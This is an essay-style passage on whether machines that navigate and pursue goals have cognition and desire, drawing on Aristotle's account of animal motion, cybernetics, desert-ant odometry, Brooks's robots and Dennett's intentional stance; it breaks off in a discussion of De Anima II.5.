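# Whether machines that navigate and pursue goals have cognition, desire and action

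## The question, and Aristotle's account of how animals move themselves

A robot vacuum cleaner maps a flat as it drives around, steers past the table legs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low. A dog crossing the same room to its water bowl also finds its way around the table legs and stops when it gets there. Most people would readily say that the dog sees the bowl and wants the water. They might say the same sort of thing about the vacuum cleaner, but usually without meaning it literally. Philosophers of mind and action ask what the dog has that the vacuum cleaner may lack, and the question arises for any machine that navigates or pursues a goal.

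One of the oldest answers comes from the Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC), who discussed what makes animals move from place to place in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) and a short treatise, *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*). His view, roughly, was that an animal goes somewhere because it apprehends something good or bad and desires or shuns it. Finding the way comes later. If he was right, a machine could find its way perfectly well without this apprehension or desire.

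*Cognition* here means any power to tell things apart that can inform movement: perception, thought, and *phantasia*, Aristotle's word for the power to have something appear to one when one is not perceiving it, as when a dog remembers where its bowl is. *Desire* (*orexis*) is the general state of pursuing or avoiding something that one apprehends as good or bad. *Appetite* (*epithymia*) is its most basic kind, the desire for what is pleasant. *Self-movement* is the movement of a whole animal that starts from its own cognition and desire. The word "animal" is not meant to rule out machines, since the question about the vacuum cleaner is whether its movement starts from anything comparable. J. A. Smith's English translation of *De Anima*, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, reverses two of these terms, using "appetite" for desire in general and "desire" for appetite.

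### The argument and its three strengths

Set out in steps, the argument from Aristotle runs like this:

1. Self-movement starts from desire for something that the mover cognises as good, or from aversion to something that it cognises as bad.
2. Only a being for which things can be good or bad can have such a desire.
3. Engineers can produce navigation and the reaching of targets in a device that has no desires and for which nothing is good or bad.
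4. So the fact that a thing navigates and reaches targets does not show that it moves itself.

Step 1 uses "moves itself" in Aristotle's narrow sense, which matters because it is the sense in which people take the dog to be doing something of its own. A vacuum cleaner moves itself in a broader sense, since its battery and motor are on board and nobody pushes it, and so does a clockwork mouse.

Step 2 is the claim that only beings that can do well or badly have desires. It does not imply that every desire aims at the desirer's own benefit, and people do want things that harm them or that benefit only others.

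The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can seem to assume the very thing in dispute. A philosopher who thinks that a desire is just an inner state that steers behaviour towards a target will reply that the vacuum cleaner does have a desire, if a modest one. But step 3 needs only one uncontroversial case of corrected, target-reaching behaviour without desire, and that case need not be the vacuum cleaner. A toilet cistern refills to the same level after every flush, and nobody supposes that it wants to be full. The philosopher can insist that even the cistern has a tiny desire, but if cisterns have desires, the claim that a robot has them is no longer very interesting.

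As it stands, the argument covers desire and the movement that starts from it. To cover cognition, it needs a parallel claim that signals from a sensor can steer a device that perceives nothing. Action in the strict sense is a separate question, because Aristotle reserves it for beings that choose.

The conclusion in step 4 is the weakest of three claims that people tend to confuse. This *insufficiency claim* is that navigation and goal-seeking do not by themselves prove cognition, desire or action. It is a claim about evidence, so a machine that navigates and seeks goals could still have all three. Similarly, a cough does not prove pneumonia, but many people who cough do have it.

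The *absence claim* is that existing machines lack cognition, desire or action. Inferring this from the insufficiency of navigation requires showing that nothing else about these machines supplies what navigation does not. That requires an account of what would supply it and an examination of how the machines are built and what they do. The claim may also be true of a vacuum cleaner but false of some other machine, and it could become false as machines change.

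A further claim, the *impossibility claim*, is that no machine could have cognition, desire or action. Examining present machines could not establish this. It requires the premise that nothing anyone could build would meet the conditions for perceiving or for having a good of its own. The usual support for that premise is Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. A person can accept all four steps above and still reject the impossibility claim.

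### What sets an animal going

Thinkers before Aristotle had treated movement as a sign of soul. In the first book of *De Anima* (available at Classics in the History of Psychology), he reports that Thales credited the magnet with a soul because it moves iron. Most of his predecessors explained an animal's movement by a soul that is itself in motion and passes its motion on to the body. Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), points out that two of Aristotle's commitments ruled out this explanation. First, Aristotle held that the soul is the set of basic powers that make a body a living one (keeping itself going, perceiving and, in some animals, thinking), not a separate stuff inside the body, and a power cannot travel. Second, he had argued in his *Physics* that nothing strictly moves itself, and that wherever there is movement,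 one thing moves a distinct thing. So an animal that "moves itself" must contain something that causes the movement without being in motion.

In *De Anima* III.9, Aristotle considers what makes animals move from place to place and argues that no single candidate explains it alone. Nutrition cannot be the source, because such movement is always for an end, and because plants take in food too and would then be able to move about. Perception is not enough, since many animals perceive but stay fixed to one spot all their lives. Intellect is not enough either, since a person can think of something terrifying without any command to be afraid, a doctor can know medicine without healing anyone, and weak-willed people follow their appetites against their own reasoning. Even desire cannot be the whole explanation, because self-controlled people have appetites they do not act on.

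The next chapter reduces the list to desire and practical thought, extending "thought" to cover phantasia so that the account fits animals that cannot reason. Aristotle then gives desire the main role. He argues that thought never moves an animal without desire, since even a person who acts on calculation acts on a wish, whereas desire can move a person against calculation. Practical thought also starts from the object of desire, because it is reasoning about how to get something the thinker already wants. On this view, a more detailed map or a better route-planner adds to what can inform movement but adds nothing to desire, which is the source of movement.

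Aristotle then applies a scheme from the *Physics*. Every movement involves an unmoved mover, which moves something else without being moved itself, a moved mover, which passes motion on while in motion (he sometimes calls this the instrument), and a thing moved. In an animal, the unmoved mover is a good that the animal can bring about by acting, the moved mover is its desire, and the thing moved is the animal.

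In Corcilius's reconstruction of the stages, the thirsty dog first sees the water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first mover is, strictly, the dog's awareness of the water and not the water "out there". A bowl of water that the dog has never noticed does not move it. In Aristotle's words, the object originates movement "by being apprehended in thought or imagination". This is only one way of causing movement. A beacon on the dock can steer the vacuum cleaner home, which makes the dock one of the causes of its movement but leaves open whether the machine apprehends the dock.

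Next, the region around the dog's heart warms if what the dog perceives is pleasant and cools if it is painful. This reaction, together with the perception that prompts it, is the desire. The warmth or cold makes a gas near the heart, the "connate pneuma", expand or contract, which turns the change of temperature into pushing and pulling. The same heating and cooling hardens or softens the flesh around the joints so that the limbs have something firm to work against. In the third and last stage, sinews pull on bones and the dog crosses the room. In *On the Motion of Animals*, chapter 8, Aristotle concedes that nobody notices these changes of temperature when they happen in a minute part of the body, but he says anyone can notice them in blind courage, panic and sexual excitement.

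Aristotle was wrong to posit connate pneuma and to place the centre of the system in the heart rather than the brain, but the order of the stages does not depend on either mistake. *Aristotle's Model of Animal Motion* (Corcilius and Gregorić 2013) compares his model with a present-day version, in which sensory nerves run from receptors at the edge of the body to a central organ, and motor nerves run from there to the muscles. A robot also has sensors, a central processor and motors, so this arrangement does not distinguish it from a dog. If anything does, it must be something that happens at the centre.

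### Pleasure, pain and the kinds of desire

Aristotle uses pleasure and pain to explain why the sight of water sets the dog moving when the sight of the skirting board does not. In *De Anima* III.7 he compares bare perceiving to merely uttering a word. When the object is pleasant or painful, the soul does something more like affirming or denying, and it pursues or avoids the object. To feel pleasure or pain, he says, is for the perceptual power to be active towards what is good or bad as such. Corcilius and Gregorić take this to mean that, at the basic level, feeling pleasure or pain is the same as perceiving things that are good or bad for the perceiver. On their reading, a thing is good for an animal if it helps keep the animal's body in its natural condition, and bad if it disrupts that condition.

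Their example is a rabbit with a pile of carrots. When the rabbit is hungry, the carrots are pleasant and it eats. After it has eaten many of them, they are no longer pleasant, and may even be unpleasant, because its body is in a different state. So the account explains both why the rabbit starts eating and why it stops. It also allows for mistakes, because Aristotle says that an apparent good can move an animal just as a real one can. A dog will lap up antifreeze, for example, because it tastes sweet. But the good must be one that the animal can bring about, so wishing that the past had gone differently doesn't move anyone to act.

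The rabbit example can support either side of the argument about machines. A vacuum cleaner heads for its dock when its battery is low and leaves when the battery is full, so the dock too "attracts" it in one state and not in another. *Aristotle's Theory of Animal Agency and the Problem of Self-Motion* (Corcilius 2021) describes desire as a "homeostatic mechanism of self-preservation on the level of perceivers", where *homeostatic* means that it keeps some condition steady, as a thermostat does. A critic of step 3 could cite this description, but a thermostat fits only the first part of it. The rest requires that the thing perceive, and that it preserve itself for its own good, whereas a charged battery may be good only for the person who wants clean floors.

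Aristotle holds that whatever has perception has pleasure and pain, and that whatever has pleasure and pain has appetite. His account therefore leaves no room for a creature that perceives its surroundings accurately but is indifferent to all of them. Even animals with no sense except touch have desire. In *De Anima* III.11 he says that they plainly feel pleasure and pain and must therefore have desire, and phantasia as well, though only in an indefinite way. Such an animal would navigate worse than a robot vacuum cleaner, but Aristotle attributes desire to it because it feels pleasure and pain, regardless of how well it navigates.

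For Aristotle, an animal can be a self-mover even when its behaviour is predictable. Corcilius and Gregorić admit that in the simplest cases an animal that perceives food is as bound to go for it as a sunflower is to turn towards the sun. They still count the animal as a self-mover and the sunflower as a mere responder, because the animal's movement passes through awareness of an object. Memory and phantasia also let animals act on things they are not currently perceiving. A hungry dog, for example, goes round the corner to a butcher's shop it cannot see because it remembers a good meal there. This makes its behaviour harder to predict, but the dog was already a self-mover before it learned about the butcher.

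Besides appetite, Aristotle names two other kinds of desire, spiritedness (*thymos*), which Corcilius explains as desire for honour and social recognition, and wish (*boulēsis*), which is rational desire. These desires can conflict. In a being with a sense of time, reason may forbid something because of its consequences, while appetite pursues what is at hand and takes it to be good without qualification. Choice, which combines desire with thinking, belongs to action in the strict sense. For animal movement in general, any kind of desire is enough, and Aristotle deliberately uses broad terms so that one explanation covers both people and insects.

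Aristotle also describes movements that do not require both cognition and desire. Digestion and similar processes involve neither. A pounding heart or an erection involves cognition, since something appears to the person, but it needs no desire and can occur against one's desire. At the end of the treatise, he says that in these cases the motion passes through the centre "as from an origin" without really originating there. This distinction is useful when considering a machine that turns away from a wall. The signal goes from the bumper through the processor to the wheels, but the processor's presence on that route does not settle whether anything started there.

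Martha Nussbaum, whose 1978 edition helped establish that the disputed treatise is authentic, and David Furley read Aristotle differently. They held that an animal is a self-mover because it sees the object *as* desirable or as having significance for it. Nussbaum assigned this "seeing as" to phantasia. Corcilius and Gregorić reply that the simple cases need no such extra power. The dog finds it pleasant to see the water because its body is short of water. It may also be aware of the water as good, but it need not be. They add that Nussbaum and Furley treat desire as primitive, whereas Aristotle repeatedly calls it a moved mover, which fits a bodily process better.

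The disagreement affects how to read "cognises as good" in step 1. On Nussbaum's reading the words are literal, and a machine would need to be able to take things as good or bad. On Corcilius's reading the animal must be aware of the thing, and the thing must be good for the animal (or appear so, through memory or phantasia), but the simplest animals need no thought or impression of goodness beyond the pleasure. This requires less of the machine's mind, but makes it more important whether the machine perceives at all and whether anything is good for it. The argument works on either reading.

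### The practical syllogism

In chapter 7 of *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asks why the same thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He answers by comparing practical reasoning with theoretical reasoning. Someone who holds two theoretical premises together thereby grasps the conclusion. Two practical premises result instead in an action, which follows at once if nothing prevents it. His plainest example is drinking. In A. S. L. Farquharson's translation, appetite says "I want to drink", sense or imagination or thought adds "this is drink", and the creature drinks. (Nussbaum's translation, in *De Motu Animalium*, has "I have to drink", which sounds more like a need.) The first premise, which Aristotle calls that of the good, expresses a desire. The second, that of the possible, expresses the recognition that something here and now would satisfy it.

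In a longer example, a person reasons about means. They need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so they need a coat. They ought to make what they need, so they ought to make a coat. They then work back through what each step requires until they reach something they can do now, and they begin making the coat there.

The term "practical syllogism" is a later label, not Aristotle's own. Corcilius argues that the syllogism illustrates what triggers movement in any animal, whereas much of the tradition takes it to depict human deliberation. On his reading, an animal moves when it has a desire and perceives a suitable object. He can point to Aristotle's remark that the activity of desire takes the place of inquiry, and to the fact that the treatise is about animals in general, most of which never deliberate. On this reading, Aristotle uses human examples because humans are the animals his readers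 know best, and deliberation adds a more roundabout way of arriving at the second premise without changing the trigger. Corcilius lists Nussbaum's essay on the subject as a different view, and John Cooper's 2020 chapter on the role of thought in animal locomotion as another recent interpretation of the passage.

A vacuum cleaner's behaviour can be written in the same form: when the battery is below some threshold, go to the dock; the battery is below the threshold; it goes to the dock. This proves very little, since a cistern's behaviour can be written that way too (when the water is low, open the valve; the water is low; the valve opens). Corcilius is explicit that the syllogism is an analogy for a causal process. In Aristotle's account, the first premise stands for a desire that the animal actually has, and the second for something that it actually perceives or imagines. A stored rule with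 the right grammar is not yet either of those things, although a defender of machine desire could argue that, in a sufficiently rich system, it could come to play the part of one.

### The quicksilver statue and the automatic puppets

Aristotle knew of moving artefacts from stories and toys, and he discusses them in connection with this problem. In *De Anima* I.3 he attacks Democritus, who thought that the soul consists of round atoms that never stop moving and drag the body along with them. Aristotle compares this view to a comic playwright's claim that Daedalus, the legendary craftsman, made his wooden statue of Aphrodite move by pouring quicksilver into it.

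Aristotle makes two objections. The first is that atoms that never rest might explain why an animal moves, but it is hard to see how they could also explain why it stops. The second is that soul does not appear to move an animal in this way, but "through intention or process of thinking". Only the second objection applies to a modern robot. The vacuum cleaner stops, turns, waits and sets off again, so its makers have solved the problem of rest that the quicksilver account could not. A defender of the insufficiency claim should therefore not rely on the idea that a machine keeps moving blindly until it runs down. The defender can still object that movement of the right kind starts from intention or thought, where "thought" is broad enough, given what book III goes on to say, to include perception and phantasia.

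Aristotle's comparison with puppets is more favorable to machines. In *On the Motion of Animals*, chapter 7, he likens the movement of animals to that of automatic puppets, in which a tiny initial movement releases the levers and makes the twisted strings strike against one another. He adds a toy wagon that a child drives straight ahead but that runs in a circle because its wheels are of unequal size. Animals' bones correspond to the wooden levers, and their sinews to the strings, which start the movement when they tighten or slacken. In both animals and puppets, a small change at the origin makes a large difference further out, just as moving the rudder a hair's breadth swings the prow. The comparison also explains how a complicated movement can unfold with nobody supervising each step, since the builder has arranged the parts so that one movement sets off the next.

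So Aristotle was willing to treat an animal's body as a mechanism, but he says the likeness ends at change of quality. Nothing in the puppet or the wagon warms, cools, swells or shrinks to produce the movement. In an animal, the same part can change size and shape as heat expands it and cold contracts it. Perception, phantasia and thought cause these changes. They have something of the power of the things themselves, which is why, he says, people shudder "at a mere idea".

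Taken literally, the first half of this contrast no longer excludes machines. A battery discharges, a sensor changes its electrical state when light falls on it, and engineers can build actuators that expand with heat. If change of quality were the whole difference between animal and puppet, the vacuum cleaner would belong with the animal. The second half is harder for a machine to meet. The changes inside an animal happen because something looks pleasant or frightening to it, and showing that a machine changes internally does not show that any of its changes happen in that way. Corcilius and Gregorić note that substances other than pneuma, such as boiling water, can also turn heat into motion, and that Aristotle knew this. They too think the central issue is whether the change that starts the process is an awareness *of* something.

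They admit that their reading leaves perception as the one irreducible link in the chain. The animal has a soul with a perceptual part, and nothing further explains what makes the change that an object produces in the animal a case of perceiving. They joke that anyone who has to bring in magic should bring in as little as possible. This economy is a virtue in an interpretation of Aristotle, but it is awkward for judging a machine, because it places the difference between the dog and the vacuum cleaner in perception, where the theory offers no mechanism to look for.

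## Describing what the machine does without assuming a mind

Nobody can locate perception by opening up a dog or a vacuum cleaner, but people can work out how each one finds its way. The best starting point for judging a particular machine is a description of how it navigates that people can accept whether or not they think it has a mind.

In ordinary language, we might say that a robot "knows where its dock is, sees the chair and wants to get round it". This is a good everyday report, but it assumes cognition and desire before anyone has argued for them. In neutral terms, the robot's memory holds coordinates for the dock, a sensor's signal changes as the robot nears the chair, and the program adjusts the wheels until the robot's estimated position matches the stored coordinates. Being at the dock is then the robot's *target*, meaning a state towards which a system corrects its behaviour,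 whether or not anything wants it. This description leaves open whether the robot sees or wants anything. Biologists can describe an ant in the same terms, and most of them would not conclude that it cannot see.

### Four mechanisms, from a thermostat to a map

The simplest mechanism is correction towards a set value. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the boiler on when its sensor reads a little below 20 and off when it reads a little above. Engineers call this *negative feedback*. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes it as a circular causal loop, in which a mechanism receives information about the result of its own action and then acts to bring that result closer to a goal specified in advance. The same loop in a vehicle will hold a compass heading or a fixed distance from a wall. A thermostat corrects the temperature of its own sensor, so if someone holds a candle under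 it, the boiler stays off while the room gets cold.

A vehicle can also steer by comparing two sensors. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of such vehicles in a 1984 book. One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel, and each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor gets more light, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, the two signals are equal and it drives straight ahead. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away. Braitenberg playfully called the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward, although they differ only in whether the wires cross and neither stores the lamp's location.

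The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built real light-seeking robots, his "tortoises", in the late 1940s. Each had a single photocell that turned with the steering until it detected a light, so it sampled different directions in turn, whereas Braitenberg's vehicles sample two at once. Grey Walter described the tortoises in generous terms, and LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* quotes his list of the abilities he meant to simulate, which includes curiosity, foresight and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability".

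These vehicles need a signal from the thing they approach. *Path integration* works without one. The traveller keeps a running sum of its own displacements and can then head straight back to where it started, even when the starting point is out of sight. If each leg of the trip has length *d* and compass bearing *θ*, the sum has two parts:

- distance east: X = Σ *d* sin *θ*
- distance north: Y = Σ *d* cos *θ*

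The *home vector* is the reverse of this sum, with length √(X² + Y²).

Suppose a walker with a 50 cm stride leaves home and goes 3 m east (6 strides), then 4 m north (8 strides). Home is now 3 m west and 4 m south, so the straight route back is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m, or 10 strides, about 37° west of south. The walker has never taken this route before. If its stride lengthens to 75 cm just before it turns for home, 10 strides in the right direction carry it 7.5 m, which is 2.5 m past home.

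The richest of the four mechanisms is building a map and searching it for a route. A robot that arrives in an unfamiliar flat has no map on which to locate itself, and it needs its position to build one. Roboticists call the methods for doing both at once *simultaneous localisation and mapping*, or SLAM. The robot estimates its position from how its wheels have turned, then compares its laser or camera readings with the map so far. It shifts the estimate to the position that fits best and adds any new walls to the map.

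To find a route, a program can divide the map into squares and number them outwards from the dock. The dock gets 0, the free squares next to it get 1, the free squares next to those get 2, and so on around the furniture. The robot reaches the dock from any square by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring square with a lower number. If someone blocks the hall with a box, the robot adds the box to the map and the program renumbers the squares, which produces a different route.

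### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food, then run home in a straight line to a nest entrance that is only a small hole in the ground. They take their direction from the sky. To find out how the ants measure distance, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, did to real ants what was done to the walker in the example above.

The ants learned to walk 10 m along a narrow channel from their nest to a feeder. After the ants had walked out on normal legs, the researchers caught them at the feeder and changed the length of their legs. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut off the ends of other ants' legs, leaving stumps. Each ant then took a piece of food and went into a second, longer channel parallel to the first. An ant that has run the full length of its home vector makes a U-turn and paces back and forth around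 the place where the nest should be, so the researchers could measure the vector's length by where the ant turned.

Ants with normal legs searched about 10.2 m from the point of release, those on stilts at about 15.3 m, and those on the shortest stumps at about 5.75 m. The test channel had no nest, so something the ants brought with them must have determined the distance.

The researchers then put the ants back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 m and those on stumps at 10.25 m. A path integrator needs no resetting between trips, because the sum starts afresh each time, though Sohn writes in *Ants on Stilts*, a news report for young readers, that the ants seemed to reset their pedometers after a few days. In the worked example, a walker who has 75 cm strides from the outset takes 4 strides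 east and 5⅓ north. The sum gives 6⅔ strides home, which at 75 cm each is again 5 m.

"Step counter" is a slightly misleading name for whatever the ants use to measure distance, because they probably do not count, and they allow for the way their strides normally lengthen as they speed up. Stride length may also not fully explain their errors. When the team filmed altered ants with a high-speed camera, they found that the stilts lengthened the stride by only about 32%, after correction for body size and speed, while the ants had overshot by 50%. A second distance gauge might account for the difference. Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, describe two gauges, one based on strides and the other on *optic flow*, the streaming of the scene past the moving eye.

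An engineer could repeat the experiment on a robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns. If the engineer fitted wheels 50% larger for the return journey, the robot would travel 50% too far. This likeness shows that the ant and the robot both store a distance in units of their own movement, but not that the robot feels anything on its way home, as an ant may, and certainly not that the ant feels nothing. Either conclusion needs a further premise, because the experiment would come out the same way whether or not either of them felt anything.

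### Purpose as the correction of error

Some people have thought that purpose, at least, needs no further premise. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device never worked very well, according to Asaro, but it convinced them of the importance of feedback. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they later defined purpose in terms of feedback.

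In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, then define successively narrower kinds. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal steers the thing as it acts.

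Their definition excludes some machines. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun is useful for hitting things, but hitting them is not part of how it works, since one can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful". Their treatment of a snake striking at a frog is less consistent. They classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback because it is too quick for signals from the frog to alter it, yet they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback at some time.

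The approach helped explain similar failures in machines and people, and suggested where to look for the fault. A machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light will swing to one side, then further to the other, and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient can sit quietly, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum mainly controls this kind of feedback.

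Rosenblueth and colleagues did not discuss the thermostat, but a thermostat with its boiler passes their test for purpose. The boiler supplies the heat, the final condition is a room at 20°C, and the difference between the room's temperature and 20°C controls the switch. If this is all that purpose means, then heating systems have purposes, in the same weak sense in which a cistern might have a tiny desire. Rosenblueth and colleagues might have accepted this, since they wanted a single vocabulary for machines and organisms. But they introduced purpose by appealing to our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, they point out, we choose to bring the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to move. Their definition requires only that the glass reach the mouth, and leaves out the awareness and the choice.

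The philosopher Richard Taylor found a problem even in the definition of behavior, on which the later definitions build. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he remarks that a perfectly static object counts as behaving if the objects around it are moving. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that serving a purpose is not the same as having one. These are reasons not to use the word "purpose", but the torpedo still differs from the clock, and a neutral description can express that difference by saying that the torpedo has a target.

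### Robots that do without a model

The 1943 definition deliberately omits a machine's internal workings. Many early roboticists built their machines on the assumption that getting about competently requires an internal model of the surroundings. Brooks describes three of these machines in *Intelligence Without Reason*: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and only then moved. They were very slow, even in rooms specially prepared for them. During the CART's long runs, shadows shifted with the sun and caused errors in its estimates of its position.

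Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argues in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, though a robot has to sense it often enough. His robot Allen ran on layers of simple control loops. In the lowest layer, each sonar echo acted as a push away from the obstacle, stronger at close range, and Allen moved in the direction of the combined push. The next layer added a random heading about every ten seconds. A further layer picked out distant places and steered towards them, using a record of the distance travelled to correct for detours caused by the lower layers.

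Brooks writes that his robot Allen "would happily sit" in the middle of a room until someone approached, and that its wandering layer generated a "desire" to head in some direction. This desire was a vector that the program added to other vectors. Brooks was surely not trying to imply that Allen had a mind, but a reader who treated such sentences as evidence about robots would reach very odd conclusions.

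A pair of toy cars called Tom and Jerry shows more clearly what Brooks had in mind. One control loop drove each car towards moving objects, and another stopped it when something in front was too close. Together the loops made each car chase things at a short distance, as if tailing them. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and it contained no number for the following distance.

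By this standard a thermostat does well. It keeps a room at 20°C by repeatedly measuring the temperature, with no model of the room, the windows or the weather. Brooks was right that a thing can do well without an internal model, but the example also shows how little doing well may require. His case was strongest against complete models. Neither an animal nor a robot can use the world as its own model where its sensors don't reach, which is why the ant has to carry a home vector and why even Allen kept track of how far it had gone.

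An observer can easily credit an animal or machine with an internal map it doesn't have. Rats that have found food in one corner of a plain rectangular box and then lost their bearings go about equally often to that corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. One theory is that rats have an internal module that represents the shape of the box. Lund and Miglino (1998), as described by LibreTexts, produced the same pattern in small wheeled robots. They bred the controllers over 30 generations, keeping those that ended up closest to the goal. The robots reached the correct corner in 41% of trials and the opposite corner in another 41%.

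The controller was only a set of weighted connections from distance sensors to motors. In open space it made the robot curve gently to the left. This curve happened to lead to a long wall from all eight starting points in the experiment, and the robot then followed the wall into a corner. Such a robot did much worse when other researchers put it in a box of a slightly different size. The rats may still have their module, since two different mechanisms can produce the same errors. But crediting a machine with a map requires examining its internal workings, or at least testing it in a different box.

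### The intentional stance

Brooks allows that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even when the robot uses no symbols that stand for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already based an account of what beliefs are on this kind of talk.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail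 is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and some computers will do. The obvious objection is that it works on everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to match, so they gave us no predictive power that we didn't have before.

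Dennett argues that belief does not depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would, he says, still be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. The Martians could predict each set of movements, but only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out what they have in common.

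The thermostat was a standing example in this debate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He held that such ascriptions are most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. We know how a thermostat works, so ascribing beliefs to it is easy but almost pointless. Saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer predicts nothing more than saying that it closes the switch below 20°C.

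Dennett accepts the thermostat too, but only as a degenerate case. The same control mechanism, attached to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal state is hardly a belief about *heat*. He then imagines giving it a camera that can pick out shivering occupants, a way to hear complaints, some facts about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more of these connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt. Eventually we cannot imagine any other setting in which it would work, and at that point, he says, it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room.

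In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposes a firmer rule than Dennett's, which he calls the *unity condition*. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical fully explains the movement, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. If it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signals, then "it does what it thinks will get it food" may be the only description that fits all the cases. The thermostat fails this condition because one kind of input always produces one kind of output.

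A vacuum cleaner with a map falls in between. It can reach its dock from the bedroom, from under the table or from behind a box in the hall, and its wheel movements on these trips have little in common except that they get it there. Its input is more like that of the sea creature with the chemical, since a low battery reading sets off every trip. An engineer can add that one search routine and one stored location explain all the trips, but this would not trouble a philosopher who already grants the machine a modest desire.

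Dennett's view is a serious alternative to the argument from Aristotle. If Dennett is right, a machine that navigates and pursues goals flexibly enough has beliefs and desires, whatever else it lacks, and only crude devices reach a target without wanting it. On the Aristotelian view, predictions that treat the machine as having beliefs and desires could all succeed without settling whether anything is good for it. Describing the vacuum cleaner more carefully can't resolve this disagreement. But both sides can use a description from the design stance, and applying Bennett's condition requires one, because we have to know which inputs lead to which outputs.

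### A checklist for the description

Four questions cover most of what such a description should contain.

1. **What does the machine store?** It may store a set value, a running sum or a map, or have nothing beyond its wiring. With a conventional program, an engineer can look. With a trained neural network it takes experiments to find out, since researchers have found maps in such networks that nobody put there.
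2. **What does it compare with what?** The answer should also say where the standard came from. Someone turned the thermostat's dial to 20, whereas the ant's home vector comes from its own journey.
3. **What does it correct?** This is often narrower than it looks, as with the thermostat, which corrects the temperature at its sensor. In Tom and Jerry, two loops pulling in opposite directions held a distance that the program never specified.
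4. **What happens when someone changes the conditions?** Different mechanisms can produce the same path on an ordinary day, so it helps to change one thing at a time and to write down beforehand what each proposed mechanism predicts.

Here are the answers for simple versions of the four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Stores | Compares | Corrects | A revealing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A set temperature | Sensor reading with set temperature | Temperature at the sensor | Warm the sensor with a candle: the boiler stays off and the room cools |
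| Vehicle with two light sensors and crossed wires | Nothing about the lamp | Left signal with right signal, through the wheel speeds | Its heading | Cover one sensor: it drives in circles |
| Path integrator | A running sum of its displacements | Distance and direction travelled with the home vector | What remains of the home vector | Carry it 5 m sideways before it turns back: it misses home by 5 m |
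| Robot with a map | The layout of the flat and the dock's position | Sensor readings with the map; estimated position with the dock's | Its position estimate and its route | Move the dock while the robot is switched off: it heads for the old place |

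## Judging whether it perceives or only responds

A candle placed under a thermostat's sensor warms it. The candle would also warm a person's hand, but the person would feel the heat. The neutral description of the thermostat includes the warming and its effects, but not feeling. Aristotle distinguishes being affected by something from perceiving it. An engineer could test a machine for some, but not all, of what he says perceiving involves.

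### Aristotle on being warmed and feeling warmth

In *De Anima* II.5 (in Smith's translation at Classics in the History of Psychology), Aristotle accepts the common view that perceiving is some sort of change caused by an outside object. He then uses knowledge to distinguish two sorts of change. We might call a child who has learned no grammar a "knower", but only because human beings can learn it. An adult who has learned grammar knows it even when not using it, and uses it when recognising a particular letter A. Learning replaces one state with its opposite, but using what one has learned doesn't, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered whenever he builds.

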